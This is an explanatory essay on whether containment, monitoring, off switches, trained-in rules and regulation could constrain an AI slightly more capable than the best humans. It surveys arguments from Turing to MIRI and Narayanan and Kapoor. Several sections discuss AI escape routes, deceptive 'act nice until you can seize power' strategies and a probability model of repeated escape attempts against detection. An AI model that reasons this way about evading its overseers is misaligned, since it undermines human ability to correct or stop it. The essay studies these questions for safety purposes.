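# Whether limits on an AI system can hold once it is slightly more capable than the best humans

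## What limits on an AI are, and what it means to exceed human ability

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) limit what a system can do by controlling which computers, accounts and machines it can reach, checking its work, keeping the means to switch it off, and training it to refuse some requests. Governments add legal limits. Researchers disagree about whether such limits would still hold if a system became slightly better than the best humans at most intellectual work. They worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the system.

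Suppose a company runs such a system on its own servers. The system finds software faults that the company's best engineers miss and writes more persuasive letters than its best lawyers, but its lead is small in both. The engineers give it access to only a few accounts, read its logs, and can cut the power. The system might stay within these limits because it has no way out, because the engineers would notice an escape attempt in time, or because its aims give it no reason to leave. The company could be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others, so it helps to sort limits by what each relies on.

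### Five kinds of limit

A limit, or constraint, is anything people impose to keep an AI's actions within bounds. The simplest kind restricts access to things like the internet, money, passwords or machinery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the example of a database that a system may read but not alter. The system then cannot change the data directly, however capable it is. Restricting access works only if the developers know every channel through which the system can affect anything. People are one such channel, because even a system that can only write text can influence readers who act on its recommendations.

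Watching means that an overseer, either a person or a weaker AI system, checks what the more capable system does. The overseer has to recognise a harmful act early enough to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a reactive defence as detection, then containment, then intervention, and point out that some harms may arrive before anyone can respond. Testing before release is also a form of watching, with the added weakness that the system may later meet conditions the testers never set up.

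An off switch depends on monitoring, because people need a reason to use it. It also has to stop the system on every machine where it runs, and the people who control the switch must be able to manage without the system afterwards. Hospital staff who relied on an AI to run their wards would hesitate a long time before shutting it off. Sienicki and Sienicki name distributed systems and human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

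Trained-in rules shape the system's own tendencies, so they stay with it wherever it runs. They rely on training having produced the right aims, which is hard to confirm from good behaviour alone. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) compares an employee who follows every order with one who cares about the organisation's mission. The two can look the same to an observer for years. Aguirre calls a system's care "genuine" if people have strong enough grounds to stake their lives on its aims, whether or not it has emotions or sentience. A system is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers intended, and it may still obey for as long as obedience suits its aims.

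Outside institutions (legislatures, courts, regulators, insurers) mostly limit what the people around an AI system may do. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI, together with strict liability for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad scope and superior intelligence. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. As with other kinds of regulation, these limits can fail if the law doesn't cover everyone who could build such a system, or if officials act more slowly than the industry.

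A small gain in the system's ability affects these five limits unevenly. A missing network cable stops a more capable system as well as a less capable one, provided nobody can talk a technician into plugging it in. Log review can fail as the system improves, because a reader who cannot follow the work cannot tell a clever solution from a clever deception. Trained-in rules might survive any increase in ability, or might fail the first time breaking them would succeed, depending on what the training produced.

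### Better than whom, and at what

The margin is how far an AI's ability exceeds that of the best humans on a stated range of tasks. Both parts of this definition cause problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with a human breadth of ability), argues that "human" is not a definite standard. People differ in talent, schooling and the tools available to them, and there is no agreed rule for how much time or money the humans should get in the comparison.

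A system could be slightly better than the best computer-security engineer alive and still be no better, or even worse, than a whole security department. The company that runs it might employ three hundred engineers who work in shifts, specialise and check each other's conclusions. An older AI model working as their assistant would help the department further. This is probably the realistic case, since a company that builds a new system usually has the previous one running.

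The AI laboratory Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in 2023. It runs from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, ties these levels to percentiles of human performance, and grades breadth and autonomy separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels still needs further specification. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with human performance. No measurement can therefore currently support a claim that a system is five per cent better than the best humans across the board.

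Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and some definitions require more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at roughly the level of the median person and reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In the report's example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, and a superintelligence would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time.

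The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010, because people can do more with better tools and a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence, hand it the problem and count the result as their own. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of humans working with it adds nothing to what it does alone. They set it aside, partly because it sets an even higher standard and partly because humans would still be needed to get results they find worthwhile from the system.

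They leave a wide range between their two levels, and they place in it a system that performs at human-expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks. A system slightly above the best humans belongs a little higher in the same range, but its advantage over any actual person would be more than slight. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as performance at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, and remarks that no human has this kind of intelligence; it is more like what a large collection of top experts would have if someone combined them. A small margin in every field therefore adds up to a large advantage over a single person overseeing the system. Much of that advantage disappears if the overseer is an institution that already employs experts in the relevant fields, such as a lawyer, a virologist, a programmer and a negotiator. The system then keeps only the advantage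 it gains from having all the knowledge in one place.

A real system's margin over humans varies from task to task. As of December 2026, AI is better than any human in parts of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about when solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the speed of quantum computers. AI is still worse than competent staff at some ordinary work. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a review of two models that Anthropic released in mid-2026, reports that Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on an American mathematics olympiad, while Fable 5 scored 29.8%, under strict marking, on a hundred real-world tasks with PDF documents.

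### Capability and power

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, given the means to act. Power is the ability to change the world against opposition, and it also depends on resources, access, allies and authority. A brilliant prisoner is highly capable but has very little power. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this distinction to AI, writing that cognitive ability does not automatically bring physical, economic, institutional or political power. Two copies of the same model can differ greatly in what they could do if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other sends messages, uses software tools and contributes to important decisions.

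Several other properties lie between a system's capability and its effects on the outside world. Autonomy is how far a system can choose and carry out steps without approval. Persistence is how long an activity continues, whether through memory, scheduled jobs or an organisation's habit of using the system. Strategic competence is the skill of anticipating opponents and revising a plan when they respond. It deserves separate attention because a system could be superb at proofs and poor at this. Anyone who claims that an AI would get past determined people has to explain why it would have this skill.

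Sienicki and Sienicki also write the relation between AI and its keepers as a difference,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. No agreed scale exists for either quantity, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can calculate with it. Still, it corrects a natural assumption. The margin compares AI with the best humans, while G compares AI with the arrangements around it, and the two can come apart. People could lose control of a system that is worse than they are at many things, if they had connected it to enough of the world and stopped paying attention. Strong safeguards could leave room to spare around a system that is better than they are. A widening gap is no proof of failure, and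 a constant one may already be unsafe.

Genewein and colleagues note that physical law and the inherent difficulty of some computations would constrain even a superintelligence. This is somewhat reassuring about systems far more capable than humans, but it offers little reassurance about systems only slightly more capable, because physical law does not guarantee that a particular off switch will work.

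### The question from Turing to Bostrom

The British mathematician Alan Turing raised the subject in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In one, he said that people might keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at crucial moments, but that the experience would still humble the species. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes the other talk, in which Turing said that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He did not explain whether people could still cut the power.

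*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good favored building the machine, and the paper's abstract opens by tying human survival to its early construction. But the machine would have to be docile before it gave its advice, and people would have to judge that advice despite being less capable than the machine.

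By 1993 the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines if they surrounded the machines with rules or physical confinement. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

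The argument from speed depends on a very large margin. In Vinge's story, the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, so one minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner. A system that thinks ten per cent faster than its keepers gets eleven days of thinking to their ten, and the story gives no reason to expect it to escape. Vinge called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and expected qualitatively better minds to matter more, because a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might still yield no human insight.

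Vinge's doubts about rules and laws concern rivalry among people, so they apply whether a machine is slightly or enormously superior to humans. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Vinge also argued that laws against building superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

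Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists four methods of capability control. Boxing confines the system, stunting restricts its abilities or information, incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it has reason to cooperate, and tripwires shut it down when it shows a warning sign. Of the five kinds of limit, boxing is restricted access, a tripwire combines watching with an off switch, and motivation selection includes trained-in rules. Bostrom held that people must have capability control or motivation selection in place before the system becomes superintelligent.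 Afterwards it might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition combined, and it may then be impossible to constrain.

A later essay, *Option control*, restates the division as one between an AI's options and its motives. If none of a system's options has a non-trivial probability of leading to takeover, its motives stop mattering for that danger, although people still have to get useful work out of it. According to the essay, discussions of AI alignment often proceed as if this kind of control were unavailable for superintelligence. An argument that assumes superintelligence does not settle whether such control is also unavailable for a system only slightly more capable than the people overseeing it.

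## The case that limits fail soon after AI passes human ability

People who expect limits to fail mostly have superintelligence in mind. They also expect AI to pass quickly through the range just above human ability, so they think a limit that held for a few months would make little difference. *The Problem*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a widely discussed statement of this view. MIRI has worked on the question for two decades and wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

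### The argument, premise by premise

MIRI's case against limits comes down to five premises. Only the last clearly needs a large margin.

1. "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." MIRI's evidence includes the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The premise needs no margin to start from, but it predicts that a large one will soon follow.

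2. "ASI is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior." (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that can finish them must keep steering back to its target. MIRI reasons that it would treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle. A system below human level could fit this description too, though MIRI grants that its resistance might be only a nuisance.

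3. "ASI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals." Developers train for behaviour they can measure, and the aims underneath may be different. This needs no margin. MIRI adds that training on human ratings breaks down once the raters cannot follow the system's solutions, and a small margin could be enough for that.

4. A misaligned system will behave well until it can win. MIRI calls "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power" a strategy that even relatively unintelligent people can manage. It therefore needs little or no margin, although hiding an aim from engineers who read every log is harder than hiding it from an acquaintance.

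5. "ASI will be able to destroy us." This is where the large margin comes in. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would get through about two hundred years of research in a week, and would beat present-day humanity as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

The factor of ten thousand comes from comparing transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think ten thousand times faster than a person. This is an estimate of what physics allows, and MIRI itself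 warns that faster thought does not speed up technology by the same factor, because experiments take time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that even "small intellectual advantages can translate into large practical advantages", and that small advantages can compound very quickly. They give the Spanish conquistadors as an example but don't pursue the point, because they expect AI's advantages to be large. The book's main argument is about a system "smarter than humanity collectively", as quoted in Lawfare, a website on law and security.

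The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people, who would eventually lose. He has also compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on human decisions. Both comparisons involve an enormous gap in ability. Russell himself says that a chess program on a laptop easily beats any human player. MIRI also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who once put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10%, and in April 2024 put the existential risk above 50%. These estimates show how worried Hinton is, but don't indicate how far AI would have to surpass humans to be that dangerous.

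Another version of the argument doesn't require AI to exceed human ability, because enough AI systems of human ability, working together, might outnumber and outspend the people opposing them.

People could also lose control without any system breaking out. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from AI that is much better than humans at making decisions. In this argument, people hand over most decisions to the AI because competence matters, and it gains others by manipulating situations. Humans then no longer control the future, which turns out badly by human values. People could hand over decisions even if the AI were only slightly better, since a company choosing between two advisers has reason to pick the slightly better one, or the cheaper one if they are equally good. Manipulating people into giving up decisions they meant to keep probably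 requires a larger advantage. The main objection AI Impacts records is that people already own software far better than they are at particular tasks, and this has not generally disempowered them.

### One open route is enough

A company that wants to contain an AI system has to close every route by which the system could get out or do harm, because one missed route is enough for containment to fail. MIRI thinks this problem is worse in the real world than in chess, because people could list a hundred methods of attack and still have covered only a small fraction of them. A superintelligence could also prepare several attacks at once.

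Suppose there are a hundred independent routes around the limits, and the engineers have a 99% chance of closing each one. The chance that they close all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so they will probably leave at least one open.

This calculation does not depend on the system's ability. A burglar has the same advantage over a museum's head of security, even one who is much cleverer. Ability matters for finding the open route and getting through it before anyone notices. A slightly more capable system would find some faults that a less capable one would miss, but the extra ability would not help if the engineers had already fixed every fault that either could find.

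Engineers could close nearly all the routes at once by cutting the system off completely. MIRI accepts that a superintelligence buried deep underground, with no network and no human contact, could be kept harmless. But that system would also be useless, because companies build AI to affect the world. Each useful connection they add is another route they have to guard.

The defenders can have the advantage instead if the limits are layered, like a locked room in a guarded building. The system has to get past every layer, while the defenders need to detect it only once. If a plan takes twelve steps and each has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has about a 28% chance of going unnoticed. Trying several plans at once gives the system more chances to succeed, but it also gives the defenders more to notice. Whether the defenders have the harder job therefore depends on how many routes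 lead directly outside and how many alarms are on each.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The engineers could prepare for what the system would do if they could predict it, but it is hard to predict what a smarter agent will do. Vinge ran into this difficulty as a novelist when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about smarter agents, opens with his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else".

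Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves, at least "without machine aid". Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves, and the programmers were much weaker players.

They could still expect it to win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the Read the Sequences site, Yudkowsky imagines a weak chess player watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. The spectator can only guess at the best move, and would make the same guess for either player. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only the spectator's forecast of who will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving.

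A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows the difference between predicting a player's moves and predicting who will win. In each position, a spectator writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator gives both players' moves the same probabilities, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If RandomBlue makes a strange move, it is probably a blunder, whereas Deep Blue probably saw something the spectator missed. Engineers who find a baffling action in a capable system's logs therefore have less reason to dismiss it as a mistake.

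The principle holds for any margin, but the amount of uncertainty depends on the margin's size. A grandmaster slightly weaker than the world champion will guess many of the champion's moves, and would be unwise to bet much on the champion winning their next game. Similarly, when a system is only slightly more capable than its engineers, they can predict more of what it does and have less reason to be sure that it will beat them. The pessimist's confidence about the outcome depends on a large gap. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates such a gap with an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century could follow a plan to cool a house with river water, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics to see why it would work. Engineers overseeing a system slightly better than they are would rarely find its plans that hard to understand.

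Predicting the result also requires knowing what the other side wants. Everyone knows a chess player wants to win, and the passenger knows the friend wants them to catch the flight. If people cannot tell what an AI wants, they may not know which outcome to predict.

Surprise is not a sign of superior ability either. According to Arbital, a system can surprise people while being less competent than they are, because it searches among options that humans find hard to consider. Superior ability may also give no advantage in a very simple domain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. This holds only while the player is confined to the board, according to Arbital, because every computer is also part of the much more complicated physical world. The practical lesson for the engineers is to rely where they can on limits that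 do not require prediction, such as a missing network cable.

### What happens over many attempts

Limits usually have to hold more than once. Suppose a system tries repeatedly to get past them. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability d, people catch the system and end the matter by shutting it down for good. Otherwise nothing changes, and it can try again. Call the chance that it eventually succeeds S. The next attempt either works, with probability p, or leaves the system where it started, with probability 1 − p − d. Therefore

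S = p + (1 − p − d)S, which gives S = p/(p + d).

With p = 1% and d = 9%, the system eventually succeeds 10% of the time. If a more capable system has p = 2% and d = 4.5%, it still fails on 98% of its attempts, but its chance of eventual success is about 31%. Doubling p and halving d quadruples the odds that the system succeeds before it is caught. If people never catch it (d = 0), it is certain to succeed eventually.

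These figures assume that the more capable system is twice as likely to succeed and half as likely to get caught. Nobody knows whether a slight gain in ability would change the odds that much. If a 5% better system had a 5% higher p and a 5% lower d, its chance of eventual success would rise only from 10% to about 11%. The formula doesn't turn small differences into large ones, so a large effect requires a threshold in the limits themselves, such as a software fault that one system can find and a slightly weaker one cannot.

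The formula also treats the attempts as independent, which is often wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the limits contain a usable fault. If they do, each attempt succeeds with probability 10%; if they don't, no attempt can succeed. The first attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but with d at 9%, the chance of eventual success is only about 5%, because there is usually no fault to find. If the system learns from its failures, though, p rises and the formula understates the chance of success.

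People may also improve the limits. If repairs after each failed attempt halved p, the system's chance of eventual success would drop from 10% to less than 2%. But people can repair only what they notice, and an attempt that "changes nothing" may be one that nobody saw. Limits also weaken over time as staff get used to the system, managers give it more access, and new versions arrive with a higher p.

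The system might not take the gamble. At p = 1% and d = 9%, a system that keeps trying is caught nine times out of ten. If it values success at 1, capture at 0, and continued obedience at some v in between, it should start trying only if v is below 0.1. Most systems with something to lose would wait, and whether a system would want to break its limits at all depends on its aims. Waiting fits MIRI's picture of a system that lies low, and it deprives people of early failures they might have learned from. It also gives them time to tighten the limits or replace the system.

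Catching one dangerous system may not prevent others from escaping. MIRI points out that a cautious company can stop after discovering that its system is dangerous, while less cautious ones carry on. If five companies each run such a system, and each system independently has a 10% chance of eventually escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 41%.

Nobody knows p or d, and tests in which escape is impossible may be a poor guide to them. Commenters debated this problem in August 2025 under the LessWrong posting of *The Problem*. A defender of MIRI's view compared AI to a dragon raised in a city, arguing that whatever its owners learn from the harmless baby has to work, on the first try, on an adult that can burn the city down, whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. A critic answered that safety methods often do carry over to new conditions, as a machine built in America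 usually works in Australia, so the defender had to say what in particular would change. The critic also accepted that it would be especially worrying if the systems were working against people, because whether people see a problem would then be closely tied to whether the system would succeed.

That seems to be where the disagreement lies. Gradual progress gives people more experience before the dangerous stage, and the critic thought that three years with AI near human level would make a takeover about a third as likely. That experience is much less useful if the systems have been hiding what they would do.

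### Arguments that control is impossible

Some researchers argue that no improvement to the limits could be enough. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make the best-known attempt to prove this. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires a checker that always decides correctly whether running any given program on any given input would do harm.

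The proof shows that no such checker can exist. It relies on Turing's result that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run for ever. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful if the first ever stops. The second program harms people if and only if the first one stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

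To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that people deciding whether a machine is harmful would have to accept some error rate, possibly an arbitrarily small one. This conclusion is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. They also admit that people are right, for practical purposes, to be confident in the billions of programs they run every day without proof of safety, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence.

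The proof does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. A simple computer with enough memory can also run any program, so the theorem applies equally to machines far below human ability. Yuan (2021), reporting on the paper for the technology site Synced, quotes Alfonseca as saying that AI at human level could not be fully controlled either, since nobody can control a human being in all circumstances. That may be true, but the theorem gives no reason to expect limits to fail when AI passes human ability, because whatever it rules out was already impossible before then.

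The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that engineers only need to check the program they are about to run, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, even though no method works for all programs. Likewise, mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem, though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs and write its code in a form that is easier to verify.

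A checker might also be cautious, allowing only programs it can prove safe and refusing everything else, including many harmless ones. The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so a cautious one remains possible. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated something similar and objected that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a specification, works only on restricted programs such as train scheduling. They argue that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted. This is a reasonable doubt about whether a provably safe system would be useful, but it is an engineering question that the theorem does not settle. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

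Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result for arbitrary systems. They propose that developers build an AI from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and require that it always stop after finitely many steps. Safety would then come from the architecture, with no need for a test at the end.

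Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this works for one fixed, finite system at one moment, and even then the check may take impractically long. A general AI might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it would still be safe after its next change. Using a second general AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because somebody would have to verify the supervisor too.

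Self-modification makes any AI system's safety hard to certify, but the theorem again concerns a method that must work in every case. A company could forbid the system to alter itself, or check each new version before running it. In Gumbau Mezquita's account, measures like confinement sacrifice some of the system's generality, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. Developers make such sacrifices with other dangerous machines, and the theorem does not establish how large the sacrifices would have to be for an AI slightly better than its engineers.

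In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) tries to make the case without computer science. He argues that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, that anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is, and that therefore no human can limit it. The second premise is weak, and Rudnick gives a counterexample to its general form. A parasitic fungus takes over an ant's muscles and makes the ant climb and bite a leaf, although the ant is more intelligent than the fungus.

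Rudnick responds by restricting the step to superintelligence, where no counterexample is known. But no superintelligence has existed, so the lack of a counterexample is very weak evidence. For a system just above human ability, the argument would need the general rule that the less intelligent can never limit the more intelligent, and Rudnick has given up that rule.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of AI is impossible, likening it to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would take the most complex software ever written, free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system kept learning and changing itself. Perfection over a century is surely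 too much to expect, but a limit with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year would have about a 90% chance of lasting that long. Showing that safety can't be perfect therefore doesn't show that failure is likely, let alone that it would come soon.

Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now, and that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures following each breakthrough. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure allows no second chance, so only bug-free software would be good enough.

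## The case that a small edge in intelligence is not power

Many critics of the pessimistic case accept that AI will become more capable than people, but doubt that it would then get its way, because it would also need money, allies, permission and equipment, and a slightly better mind supplies none of these by itself. The closest discussion of a small edge is Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, defines superhuman systems as ones "somewhat more capable than the most capable human" and asks what they would still lack.

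### Where human power comes from

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of other people discovered, built and organised. If he were twice as clever, he would still use the same phones and banks as everyone else, and could afford only a bit more of what they offer.

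The same goes for inventing things. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. Grace thinks that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman system to invent better weapons on its own is expecting one person to do the work of a society, and so overestimates the system by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

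On this view, a company that builds such a system has gained one exceptionally good employee. A human employee could save up and start a rival firm, but the AI's earnings go to its owners, and it has no property, vote or office unless people grant them.

Grace points out two weaknesses in her argument. First, a company can run many copies of a system, so the total amount of AI work matters as well as the quality of each copy. Grace thinks that AI systems which together slightly surpassed von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million modern civilisations probably could. We can't tell from a small margin per copy where the total would fall between these two. Second, she guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, the abilities that made humans powerful.

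The other weak spot is that some problems don't get easier when more people work on them. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve a ten. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a ten either, so the first AI that can is better than all of humanity combined, even though it is only slightly better than the best human. Building a factory isn't this kind of problem, but finding a hidden software fault might be, if it takes one insight that no engineer has had.

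The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has revived the distinction between intelligence and power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he objects that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, because it counts command of a state as intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that powerful people hire intelligent people, as governments hire physicists, so power depends on intelligence even if the ruler has little of it. That seems right, but the physicists did not gain control of the governments that hired them.

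### Keeping power from a capable system

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their approach to safety on the distinction between capability and power. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that a capable system must acquire a great deal of power before it can cause a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think they can't stop such a system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from becoming powerful, and they expect much less from training the right aims into it.

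Many methods for limiting AI systems come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, each system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a process when it crosses a set threshold, and designers can make actions reversible. Suppose an AI prepares a company's invoices, and the bank releases large payments only after two named people sign. Becoming 5% better at accounting would not let the AI sign for either of them. To get an unauthorized payment released, it would still have to deceive both people or get around the bank's system, and skill at accounting is of limited use for either.

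Narayanan and Kapoor rely on AI systems earning access gradually, rather than on a person approving every action. They expect that such a person would end up approving actions without checking them, or that the company would lose business to a less careful rival. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

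Grace points to corporations as a precedent. They pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and have interests that only partly match the public's. An argument that any such entity will take control of the future would apply to them too, yet people mostly keep them in check. Someone could answer that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. Grace holds that the argument about AI then has to include this difference and show how much it matters.

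Gradual trust works well against a system that misunderstands instructions, but much less well against one that behaves until it has enough access, which is the kind MIRI predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They note that leading models have already shown some deception, and argue that developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and using other AI to help. They may be right, but their case depends heavily on detection, because a deceptive system would pass the tests used to decide whether it gets more access.

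*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly. It accepts that these controls suit AI close to human level, and says they might even work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". But it compares using them against much more capable systems to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The AI Futures Project concludes that people should make sure a superintelligence never wants to harm them.

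This reply mainly disputes that the margin will stay small, so it concedes much of the argument about a small margin. The comparison to Mossad is also a little unfair. Mossad is dangerous because its clever officers have agents, money, equipment and a state behind them, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose to withhold such resources from AI systems.

But people may not withhold them. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that the American armed forces already use AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about power. A hospital can require its doctors to make the final decision on treatment, but that doesn't protect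 patients if the doctors start approving the AI's recommendations without reading them.

They have since stated their position more conditionally. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that repeatedly improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They call alignment one part of a broad set of defences and want resilience, the part they consider most neglected, to become central.

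### Planning in an unpredictable world

Even a system with plenty of resources would have to use them well. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they doubt that extra intelligence helps much with strategies that take years to work and depend on the behaviour of many other people.

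Barak and Edelman compare long-term strategy to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its lead shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither beats the seasonal average. If politics and business are similar, a brilliant strategist and a competent one will predict a decision's effects ten years later about equally well. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish data in which doctors outscored company heads and politicians on cognitive tests.

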